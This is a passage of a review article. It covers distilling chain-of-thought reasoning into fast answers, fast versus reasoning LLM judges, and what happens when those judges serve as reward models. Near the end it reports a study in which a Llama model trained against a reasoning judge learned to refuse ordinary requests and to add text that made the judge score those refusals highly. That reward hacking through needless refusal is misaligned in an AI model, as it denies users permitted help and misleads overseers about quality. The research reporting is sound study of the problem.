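*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) mathematically analyzes the gradual removal of written steps for parity, the problem of telling whether a set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The written steps work in rounds, combining the bits in pairs, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. Training replaces the steps with blanks, one round at a time. The blanks give the model extra positions for parallel computation.

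### Smaller models that still reason in writing

Reasoning distillation usually means training a small model on the full written reasoning of a large one, so that the small model also reasons in writing before it answers. Each word takes less compute, but the small model still deliberates, so any accuracy it loses comes from its smaller size and not from skipping the written reasoning.

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 math problems and averaged their scores on five math tests. The solutions were either long, with the teacher model reflecting on its own work, or short and direct. Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 34.2 after training on short solutions and 27.0 after training on long ones. The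 32-billion-parameter model did better with long solutions, scoring 73.0 compared with 59.3 for short ones. The researchers call this the small model learnability gap. The 3-billion-parameter model did best when trained on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short, scoring 45.9 compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone.

The long and short solutions came from different teachers, so length may not be the only cause. A math-specialized version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a much smaller gap, and the researchers suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow long solutions. Whatever the cause, the strongest available teacher isn't necessarily the best one for a small student.

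*NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares a student trained on the teacher's reasoning and answers with one trained on the final answers alone. The first scored 37.6% and wrote 8,740 tokens per response, while the second scored about 34% with roughly 320 tokens. The second student's score was only slightly lower despite its much shorter responses, but 320 tokens leave room for a short worked solution, so it did not answer in a single pass either.

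### Lessons written into the prompt

Another way to avoid repeating the same reasoning is to write down its conclusions as instructions. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reason Wide, Not Deep* for models that carry out multi-step tasks, such as helping a customer or editing a spreadsheet. They gave a coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, the logs of 35 to 50 training tasks. The agent looked for recurring mistakes and wrote 40 to 130 lines of rules, called a skill, for one to three dollars. They then added the skill to the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini, with its reasoning mode switched off and its weights unchanged.

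| New tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with skill | Reasoning on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% | 151% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% | 68% |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% | 55% |
| Retail support | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% | 332% |

The retail percentage means little, because reasoning raised the score by only 2.5 points, or one task in 40. With the skill, the model also wrote only a quarter to a third as much as it did with reasoning on.

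The logs contain an example of how a few rules could help so much. In the household game, the model without the skill was told to put a cool tomato in the microwave. It never cooled the tomato, and it repeated "look" twenty times until it ran out of moves. The skill contained a rule that words like "cool" call for an action, and another against repeating commands that change nothing. With reasoning on, the model had to work out such rules again in every task, and sometimes failed to. The skill could beat the reasoning mode because a rule drawn from 50 tasks is more reliable than one worked out during a single task.

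Singh and colleagues conclude that skills replace the part of reasoning that is the same in every task. They attribute the remaining gap to tasks that need task-specific reasoning, such as a phone fault that depends on the customer's plan and what the customer has just switched off. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the tasks that still failed had the longest chains of dependent steps.

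The spreadsheet result is also fragile. The main results used logs from the model with reasoning off. When the researchers added logs with reasoning on, the agent wrote a different skill, which scored 46.0%, barely above the 44.7% without any skill. They produced each skill only once, so they can't tell whether the extra logs did harm or skills just vary that much. In a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, a skill lowered retail success from 60.0% to 55.8%.

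### Which tasks survive

The tasks that models could still do well after compression mostly have one rule that covers every input, and steps that are few or can run in parallel. A model can find the last letters of all the words at once, and the coin question only requires counting flips, since their order doesn't matter. Ignoring a stated opinion and following a shop's procedures also work the same way each time. Compression works less well when each step depends on the result of the previous one and the steps differ from case to case.

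On very easy questions, models lose no accuracy by answering without written reasoning. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, collected 422 questions that four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters always answered correctly without long reasoning. On these questions, 28 reasoning models wrote 13.8 times as much on average, and a few small ones were right only about 80% of the time. Sometimes they found the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. The comparison favors the fast models, though, because the researchers chose questions that those models never got wrong. Qwen3-1.7B was about equally accurate with its reasoning on or off.

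As models have improved since the Llama 2 experiment, they have become able to solve many more problems without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports tests of OpenAI's newest model at the time. The testers told the model to begin its reply with the final answer and confirmed that it used no reasoning tokens. It solved 97% of problems in GSM1k, a set similar to GSM8K. It scored 77% on competition math, compared with 39% for the earlier GPT-5.5, and 89% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 64%. But it solved only 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKen puzzles, in which each number restricts the others.

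The testers estimate that, without reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of their benchmarks, so they added ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that it would fail them all. Without these, the same calculation gives 2.5 hours. The estimated task length for an 80% success rate, with the imaginary benchmarks included, is only about a minute and a half.

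These tests don't measure what distillation contributed, because they examine a finished model and don't compare a student before and after training. Fortune (2026) also reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs some of its computation repeatedly before producing a word, so its direct answers are not strictly single forward passes. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, puts the depth of that computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Scores for a model's "non-reasoning" mode are an even looser measure of answering without written reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that mode 45 points on a broad index, against a median of 7 for comparable models, but the model wrote 12 million tokens of answers during the test.

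Extra computation helps on some tasks even when the added text contains no reasoning. Including the numbers from 1 to 500 in the prompt as filler raised Astra's competition math score by about 12 points. But filler did not help the small transformers in the cup game, where each move builds on the last.

The clearest evidence that extra steps cause errors comes from a set of questions that Subramani published on the forum LessWrong in September 2026. Four of them ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to a certain city's airport, and the versions differ only in how they identify the city:

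| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each version adds a step to the one above it, and Astra's accuracy falls each time. The difference between 70% and 62% could be chance, since each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question. Each added step also requires another fact, which could explain some of the decline. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it without written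 reasoning.

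## Fast judges compared with reasoning judges

Researchers often compare fast and slow judges, but they have rarely trained a fast judge on a slow judge's verdicts. In the clearest exception, Yu and colleagues distilled a slow judge with much the same method they used on last letters and math problems.

### A distilled judge that beat its teacher

The teacher was Llama 2 70B running Branch-Solve-Merge, a method introduced in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023). It compares two answers in three stages:

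1. In the branch stage, the model reads the user's question and lists criteria that suit it.
2. In the solve stage, it scores the answers on each criterion in a separate call.
3. In the merge stage, the program averages the scores, and the answer with the higher average wins.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a user asks why their coffee tastes watery. One answer suggests several causes, and the other only asks how the user made the coffee. The first gets 4 out of 5 on all five criteria. The second gets 2 on four of them and 1 on the fifth, so it loses with an average of 1.8 to the first answer's 4.0.

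This procedure takes five to six times as much computation as an ordinary judgment. Yu and colleagues ran it on 19,672 pairs of answers from the OASST2 dataset, judging each pair in both orders and dropping it if the winner changed. On test pairs from the same dataset, the teacher's winner changed for 30% of pairs, so the filter probably removed about 6,000 training pairs. The student, also Llama 2 70B, then learned to output only the winner, which takes four tokens.

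They tested the judges against human preferences on 273 new OASST2 pairs and on MT-Bench, a less familiar set that covers eight subjects.

| Judge | Agreement, OASST2 | Winner changed with order, OASST2 | Agreement, MT-Bench | Winner changed with order, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, direct | 32.0% | 56.7% | 28.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama 2, chain of thought | 45.2% | 37.7% | 58.9% | 30.8% |
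| Teacher | 49.1% | 30.4% | 64.5% | 21.1% |
| Student | 58.4% | 12.2% | 72.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4, direct | 44.7% | 35.5% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 48.7% | 28.2% | 73.8% | 16.2% |

The student agreed with people more often than its teacher on both sets. On MT-Bench it was ahead in every subject:

| Subject | Llama 2, direct | Teacher | Student | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
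| Writing | 49.0% | 63.1% | 70.8% | 65.4% |
| Role play | 58.9% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Humanities | 66.7% | 70.7% | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| Science and engineering | 66.7% | 76.2% | 79.6% | 75.5% |
| Extracting information | 48.5% | 57.0% | 61.7% | 76.3% |
| Coding | 62.2% | 70.6% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Reasoning | 54.9% | 64.7% | 70.7% | 78.8% |
| Math | 60.0% | 61.7% | 77.0% | 73.3% |

These results are evidence against the prediction that a fast judge must be worse than the slow judge it learned from. Part of the student's lead comes from consistency. People's preferences don't depend on which answer is listed first, so a judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped can't match them in both orders. Because the filter kept only pairs with a stable winner, the student could learn to ignore the order. The scores by subject must count changed verdicts differently from the overall score,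 since direct Llama 2 averages 58% by subject but scores only 28% overall. The student still leads its teacher by an average of 6 points on the scores by subject.

The improvement also depended on the teacher. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct verdicts instead, it averaged 61% across the eight subjects, compared with 72% for the student. A student trained to write out an evaluation before its verdict averaged 69%, so writing out the evaluation did not help.

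However, deliberation barely helped the teacher in math, where the student's lead was largest. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7% of math comparisons when it deliberated, and the same model agreed on 60.0% when it judged directly, so the student had little benefit to lose. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply general criteria such as relevance and clarity without writing out its reasoning. It doesn't test a teacher that reaches its verdict by working through a long problem, and the same kind of distillation failed on the math problems in GSM8K.

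### What reasoning adds to one model

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built judges with a fast and a slow mode from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In fast mode, the model reads a question with two answers and chooses whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" has the higher probability after a single forward pass. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches the model to slow mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

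The researchers first trained the fast mode on 20,000 pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. They then trained the slow mode by reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that ended in the right choice. They tested both modes on three benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench includes answers with subtle errors and varies the style of the answers. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to hard questions, in which one answer is objectively correct.

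| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, fast | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| 4B, slow | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| 8B, fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| 8B, slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| 8B, switching between modes | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (one pass) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |

The benefit of reasoning depended heavily on the subject. On RM-Bench, it raised the 8B model's accuracy by 1.2 points on chat and 1.4 on safety, but by 10.9 on code and 13.7 on math. On JudgeBench's reasoning questions, it raised accuracy from 58.6% to 77.6%. On the knowledge questions, it lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 61.9%, and the 4B model's by 5.6 points. This makes sense if those questions mostly require facts, because a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

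RM-Bench also labels its pairs easy, normal or hard according to style. A pair is easy if the better answer is also the more elaborately written one, and hard if the worse answer is. Reasoning added 10.1 points on easy pairs, 7.7 on normal ones and 5.9 on hard ones. The smaller gain on hard pairs doesn't contradict the larger gains in math and code, because the labels don't indicate how many steps a judge needs.

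Reasoning also introduced errors. Of 7,962 RM-Bench judgments, the 8B model's slow mode corrected 952 of the fast mode's errors but got 331 wrong that the fast mode had got right. Wu and colleagues attribute the new errors to overthinking. Some are probably due to chance, because when both modes guess between two answers, one can be right while the other is wrong.

The hybrid version starts in fast mode and switches to reasoning only if two measures of confidence are both below their thresholds. The first is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts, |P(A) − P(B)|. The second is the average of −log p over the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B", which falls as these irrelevant tokens become more likely. The thresholds are the averages of the two measures on training pairs that the model judged correctly. For the 8B model they are 0.642 and 15.1. If this model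 gives "A" 80% and "B" 20%, the difference is 0.6, so it switches to reasoning if the second measure is also below 15.1.

This rule cut the number of tokens by 22.5% on average without lowering average accuracy. It cut tokens by 39% on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where the fast mode was seldom confident. In total, the model decided 5,687 of 14,632 cases without reasoning. It got 214 of these wrong, including 64 that the slow mode would have judged correctly. With the first measure alone, the rule would have cut tokens by 41%, but average accuracy would have been about a quarter of a point lower.

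### How much training data can replace

The last row of the table shows a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score in a single pass. On average it scores within a point of the slow 8B judge, and it beats that judge on two of the three benchmarks. Both are built on Qwen3 8B, but the scalar model learned from 20 million annotated preferences, compared with 20,000 pairs in Wu and colleagues' training set. As in board games, more training can apparently replace some deliberation. It replaced less on RM-Bench, where the scalar model was 5.6 points behind.

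Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Think Twice* that one-pass judges may miss subtle errors because a model that must rate accuracy, logic, safety and style all at once may examine none of them closely, which they call "judgment diffusion". Their judge therefore works in two turns. It first picks a few of nine criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads the answers with those problems in mind. Training rewards the judge only for using the correct format and making the right final choice.

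Jiao and colleagues' direct evidence for diffusion is weak. They counted the tokens an earlier judge used on each criterion and found that it spread them thinly, but that judge already reasoned in writing. The benchmark comparison also depends on the choice of scalar model. The two-turn judge with 8 billion parameters scores 85.0 on RM-Bench, compared with the 67.3 they report for an older scalar model with 27 billion. The newer Skywork model scores 82.6, so better training removes most of that difference without written reasoning.

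### Verdicts to read off and verdicts to derive

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no text. The paper compares it mainly with GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. JEV took a median of 0.15 seconds per judgment and cost $0.044 per thousand judgments, compared with 1.89 seconds and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra.

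The two judges tied at 92.5% on 1,500 RewardBench pairs. On HaluEval, which asks whether supplied evidence supports an answer, JEV scored 87.3% and GPT-6 88.4%. But on JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. Li and colleagues then grouped cases from all the benchmarks, including RM-Bench, by the skill they require:

| Skill | JEV's accuracy minus GPT-6's, in points |
|---|---|
| Judging chat quality | +2.2 |
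| Recognizing when to refuse a harmful request | +2.0 |
| Checking an answer against supplied evidence | −1.1 |
| Recognizing when to answer a harmless request | −1.6 |
| Expert knowledge | −7.0 |
| Checking that an answer follows instructions | −7.6 |
| Code | −12.9 |
| Math | −14.3 |
| Logic puzzles | −27.6 |

They conclude that JEV matches the reasoning judge when the verdict can be read off the text but does worse when it must be derived. The same pattern appears within code alone. On one set of code pairs, where the bugs are visible in the text, both judges got 99% to 100% right. On another set, where a judge has to trace what the program does, JEV trailed by 21.4 points.

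This explanation fits JEV's deficit on expert knowledge less well. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning did not help on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, so the deficit may come from JEV storing less knowledge than GPT-6, which is presumably a much larger model.

To measure difficulty, Li and colleagues counted how many of 13 other language-model judges got each case wrong. On the 3,286 cases that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 99.7%. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%, and many of those labels are doubtful. GPT-6's whole lead came from the cases in between. JEV trailed by 13.1 points on cases that three to five judges got wrong and by 15.3 on cases that six to nine got wrong. On JudgeBench alone, it trailed by 28.9 and 42.2 points.

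Four of those 13 judges answered without reasoning, so the cases that three to five judges miss may often be ones that need reasoning. If so, the moderate difficulty is another sign of missing steps. JEV's errors were also rarely unique to it. Of the 3,741 cases that at least 12 of the 13 judges got right, JEV missed 19 and GPT-6 missed 25. That is reassuring for routine cases but is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, because a case that is rare in JEV's training data could still be easy for other models.

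### Elaborate wrong answers

JEV is more easily misled by style than GPT-6. On 500 RM-Bench prompts, JEV was right 85.4% of the time when both answers had the same style and 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. GPT-6 fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. When the wrong answer was more elaborately written, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 21.8 points on code and 23.4 on math. When the better chat answer was more elaborately written, JEV beat GPT-6 by 10.1 points, which suggests that JEV relied partly on style in both situations.

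Skipping written reasoning doesn't by itself cause this weakness. The fast mode of Wu and colleagues' 8B judge scored 81.5% when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 79.4% when the right answer was. The Skywork scalar model scored 70.6%, below JEV, in Li and colleagues' test with elaborate wrong answers. Fast judges evidently differ a lot in how much they rely on style, and training data is a likely reason.

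Answer length doesn't explain JEV's deficit on JudgeBench. JEV still trailed by 19 points on the 169 pairs whose answers were within about 15% of each other in length.

### What people decided in disputed cases

Benchmark labels contain errors, so Li and colleagues took a subset of 990 cases and had a team member re-judge those that either JEV or GPT-6 had apparently got wrong. The reviewer did not see the original labels or the judges' verdicts. Of the 69 JudgeBench cases on which the two judges disagreed, the reviewer favored GPT-6 in 57 and JEV in one, with 11 undecided. In reasoning, coding and math, the reviewer favored GPT-6 in all 43 decided cases.

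The review also found a difference between the judges that the RewardBench labels had hidden. It favored GPT-6 in 17 of 29 disagreements and JEV in five, which put JEV 3 points behind on the subset's 400 pairs. On HaluEval, both judges were marked wrong on 26 of the reviewed answers, but the evidence did not support the benchmark's label for 24 of them. With corrected labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%. Noisy labels can thus make a fast judge look closer to a slow one than it is, because both lose points for correct judgments and wrong labels obscure real differences.

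In one test, reasoning models had no useful advantage. Li and colleagues asked judges whether 200 general responses contained false statements, without giving them evidence to check against. JEV agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of the responses and GPT-5.4 on 56.0%. Both rates are close to guessing, although both judges were highly confident.

### Judging what a particular user wants

A judge may also need to recognize that different users want different answers to the same question. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on this. Each of its 1,097 items contains four answers in different styles and a request tailored to each answer. For example, someone who asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery wants a short, formal answer, while someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers wants a longer, casual one.

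Even the best models did poorly. The same Skywork scalar model scored highest at choosing between two answers, with 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. No model picked the right answer out of four more than 49.3% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Zhou and Li also worded each request in three ways and checked whether a model ranked the four answers in the same order each time. Scalar models balanced accuracy and consistency best. Among generative judges, which rate answers using a language model's own text or token probabilities, the more accurate ones tended to be less consistent.

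Generative judges need not reason at length, so this does not show that deliberation makes judges inconsistent. Their results also depend heavily on how they produce a score. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly between two answers 66.8% of the time when Zhou and Li used its token probabilities as the score, but only 43.8% when it rated each answer separately. The second result is worse than guessing, probably because separate ratings often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

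The results by subject are closer to the earlier pattern. Reasoning was the hardest subject for scalar models, and writing was the hardest for generative models. The Skywork model chose correctly in 65.9% of reasoning comparisons and 73.1% of chat comparisons.

### Separating deliberation from training

Only the Branch-Solve-Merge student is known to have learned from the slow judge it was compared with. In the other comparisons, differences between the fast and slow judges therefore reflect different models and training data as well as missing deliberation. This problem is worst for JEV, whose size and training are secret. Wu and colleagues avoid part of it by using one model for both modes, but they trained the modes by different methods, and the fast mode never learned from the slow mode's verdicts. Training the slow mode left the fast mode's scores almost unchanged, so better reasoning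 did not automatically improve fast judgments.

In Li and colleagues' tests of open models, tuning could add about as much accuracy as a little reasoning. Without extra training, Qwen3.8 27B was right on 83.5% of their public test cases when the researchers read its verdict directly from the label probabilities. With a low reasoning setting, it averaged about 88.4%, calculated from its scores on the three benchmarks. Nine versions that developers had tuned to give direct verdicts scored between 85.2% and 89.0%. On JudgeBench, however, the best open fast judge scored 82.6%, well below GPT-6's 93.1%.

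An experiment could separate these effects with one model that can judge with or without reasoning. Researchers would collect the verdicts it reaches with reasoning on many pairs whose correct labels they know, including pairs on which those verdicts are inconsistent. They would then train two copies to judge without reasoning, one on these verdicts and the other on the correct labels for the same pairs. Finally, they would compare both copies with the original model using reasoning on new pairs.

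The difference in accuracy between the slow judge and the first copy would measure what distillation lost, with the model and the training questions held constant. The difference between the copies would measure how much the slow judge's mistakes reduced its student's accuracy. If neither copy matched the slow judge, researchers could repeat the training with ten times as many pairs. If the gap shrank, that would suggest the copies had too little data. If it persisted on problems with many dependent steps, even in a larger student, that would suggest a single pass is not enough for those problems.

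The test pairs would need to vary one property at a time, since existing benchmarks mix several. Researchers could lengthen a calculation while keeping its topic and writing style fixed, or make a topic rarer in training without adding steps. If exactly one of the two judges were right on a quarter of the pairs, researchers would need about 800 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference in accuracy. The JudgeBench set that Li and colleagues used has only 350 pairs, spread over four subjects.

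## What happens when a fast judge trains other models

On a fixed test, a judge's mistake affects one case. When developers use the judge as a reward model, another model trains on its scores and may learn to produce the misjudged outputs far more often. If that model later serves as a judge, it can pass the mistake on. A weather model doesn't have this problem, because its forecasts don't change the weather.

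### Designs that turn slow judgment into fast answers

Iterated distillation and amplification is the proposal that depends most directly on distillation. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, designed it for tasks too large for one person to do or check, such as comparing two plans for a city's transit system. In the amplification step, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each plan would cost and whom it would serve. Copies of a fast model answer these, and the person combines the answers. In the distillation step, the fast model learns to give the combined answer directly. The improved model then answers the smaller questions in the next round. Unlike expert iteration in board games, this cycle has no final result to correct it, so the only standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits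 questions and combines answers.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced an Anthropic training method of the same name that uses distillation twice. In the first, a language model answers a request meant to provoke harmful output, criticizes its answer according to one of about ten written principles, and rewrites it. In one example, the model recommends an app for getting into a neighbor's wifi, criticizes this as an invasion of privacy, and revises its answer to advise against it. The researchers then train a model to give the revised answer immediately.

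The other use of distillation produces a fast judge. A model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, in some versions after writing a chain of thought. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score individual answers, and its scores then guide further training. Writing a chain of thought significantly improved the larger models' verdicts on 438 test comparisons. On average, human raters preferred the final assistant to ones trained on human labels of harmfulness, but that preference does not measure how much accuracy the reward model lost relative to the verdicts it learned from.

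Deliberative alignment, by contrast, trains a student model to reason in writing before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes a process in which a reasoning model receives a request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then remove the policy and train the student on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so the student must remember the policy.

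Some loss between teacher and student remains. Pathmanathan and Huang tried many pairings of teachers and students and found that larger or safer teachers did not reliably produce safer students. In many cases where a student's single answer to a harmful request was unsafe, more than half of eight attempts were safe. They then chose, from eight attempts, the answer whose internal representation was least like that of the student before safety training. This reduced the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks but also somewhat reduced general ability. The result suggests that the unsafe answers came partly from earlier behavior that the new reasoning had not replaced.

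### Errors that build up over rounds

Suppose an amplified answer depends on ten sub-answers, each right with probability 0.99, and errors are independent. The probability that all ten are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The error rate rises from 1% for each sub-answer to nearly 10% for the amplified answer, and the next fast model learns from these amplified answers.

One reply is that the slow system can check its parts. If three independent copies answer each sub-question and the majority wins, the error rate falls from 1% to

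3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%, and all ten sub-answers are right 99.7% of the time. But voting, like pooling predictions, does nothing about a blind spot that all the copies share. If half of the 1% error is shared, voting still leaves an error rate of about 0.5%, and all ten are right only about 95% of the time. Copies of a single network have the same weights, so most of their errors are probably shared unless developers train the copies separately or vary the question.

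Supporters of the proposal can still argue that amplification removes errors faster than distillation adds them, but whether it does depends on the size of the amortization gap. In an invented example, a system needs ten sub-answers in every round, decides each by a vote of three independent copies, and gains a fixed amount of new error each time it distills the result. If distillation adds half a percentage point, the error rate settles at about 0.6%. Doubling the gap to a full point makes the system collapse, and this is hard to detect early because the error rate is still only 2% after six rounds and 3% after ten, before passing 50% in the fifteenth.

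Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy problems, with a short program in place of the person. In one problem, the network receives a rearrangement of up to 64 items and must output an item's position after the rearrangement is repeated k times. The program splits the repetitions in half. For 32 repetitions, it queries the network for the item's position after 16, then for the position an item starting there would reach after another 16.

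Errors passed from one level to the next. The network was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and that system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than the network was on the level below. But the losses were small enough for the method to learn all five tasks almost as quickly as a network trained on correct answers. The method needed the program to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

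In the shortest-path problem, the program also corrected some of the network's errors. It collected two candidates for the next step of a route, tested whether each was really connected to the starting point, and kept the better one. These tests were always correct. The experiment shows that compounding errors need not ruin the cycle when the rules for splitting and checking questions are exact. It did not test whether people can split questions about honesty or harm equally well, which Christiano and colleagues left to future work. Developers could limit the build-up of errors by amplifying once with a very large slow system and distilling once, but each training example would then take much more work to produce.

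### Outputs selected for the judge's mistakes

The calculations above treat errors as random, but training against a judge favors outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose one output in 1,000 is a bad answer to which the judge gives its highest score. This hardly matters when outputs are chosen at random. But if a system generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it selects such an answer 9.5% of the time, and with 1,000 outputs 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

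The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its preferences between pairs of outputs. The researchers then optimized a language model's outputs against each small reward model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n outputs, the gold score followed

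R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized outputs and the original model's. The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the judge's errors take over. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

Larger reward models and more training labels improved gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early, so it did not help.

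Noise in the judge's scores can explain why the real gain is smaller than those scores suggest. But under simple assumptions about that noise, the gold score would never fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the judge may keep rewarding length after it has stopped being useful. Prior-data fitted networks showed the same weakness on tables outside their training range, but here optimization itself pushes the inputs out of range. Both the gold model and its imitators were fast, so the experiment does not show what missing deliberation adds to the problem.

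*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), addresses how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. Their model treats the true quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the judge learns from M comparisons, a fraction p of all answers suits any given request, and the optimized model may diverge from the original by at most K nats, the average gain cannot exceed

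σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With pM equal to 1,000, the bound stops rising at about 7.6 nats of divergence, where the gain is 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times as much data raises that gain only to 5.4. Curves of this kind closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. More data makes a judge safer to optimize against, but with sharply diminishing returns. The theorem is stricter than reality in assuming that a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, since a real judge can generalize to similar answers.

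### Reasoning judges under the same pressure

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained fast judges and reasoning judges on the same teacher's scores, then used both kinds to train other models. The teacher was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The fast judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score directly. The main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned first from the teacher's written reasoning and scores, then through reinforcement learning.

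The judges trained language models for up to 1,200 steps, while the teacher scored the results on 1,000 new requests. In the table, an agreement of 100 means a judge always gives the teacher's score, and 0 means it agrees no more than it would by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with teacher on a fixed test | Teacher's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, 14B | 87.8 | Low by the end |
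| Fast, 14B, with the teacher's checklist for each request | 89.7 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the teacher's reasoning | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the teacher on a fixed test poorly predicted what happened in training. The 14B fast judge agreed with the teacher more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but models trained with the fast judge ended up with near-perfect scores from it and poor scores from the teacher. Larger fast judges delayed the decline in teacher scores but didn't prevent it. Longer reasoning helped. Models exploited an 8B judge more when it wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict than when it wrote 200, and the judge that wrote about 980 gave the best results.

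The high scores were misleading, however. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs of a Llama 3.1 model trained by the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the teacher to score the refusals highly. Rewriting the teacher's instructions did not prevent this. The outputs also got high scores from GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where this small model scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

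The reasoning judges probably copied the teacher closely enough to share its weaknesses, so outputs that exploited the judges also exploited the teacher. The fast judges had errors of their own, which training exploited before it found outputs that also exploited the teacher. Deliberation seems to have reduced the gap between judge and teacher, but the teacher's own error remained, and users got useless answers with either kind of judge. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a judge but warned that this might change. The Llama model found a way to do so through trial and error alone.

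The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of deliberation, because the successful judges also learned from the teacher's reasoning, and judges that reasoned without having seen it failed. Researchers could separate the two factors by training a judge on the teacher's reasoning and then gradually removing the written steps, as Deng and colleagues did for multiplication. If the resulting fast judge still succeeded, the important factor would be training on the teacher's reasoning, and the judge would not need to reason when giving a verdict.

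### Students that exploit their teachers

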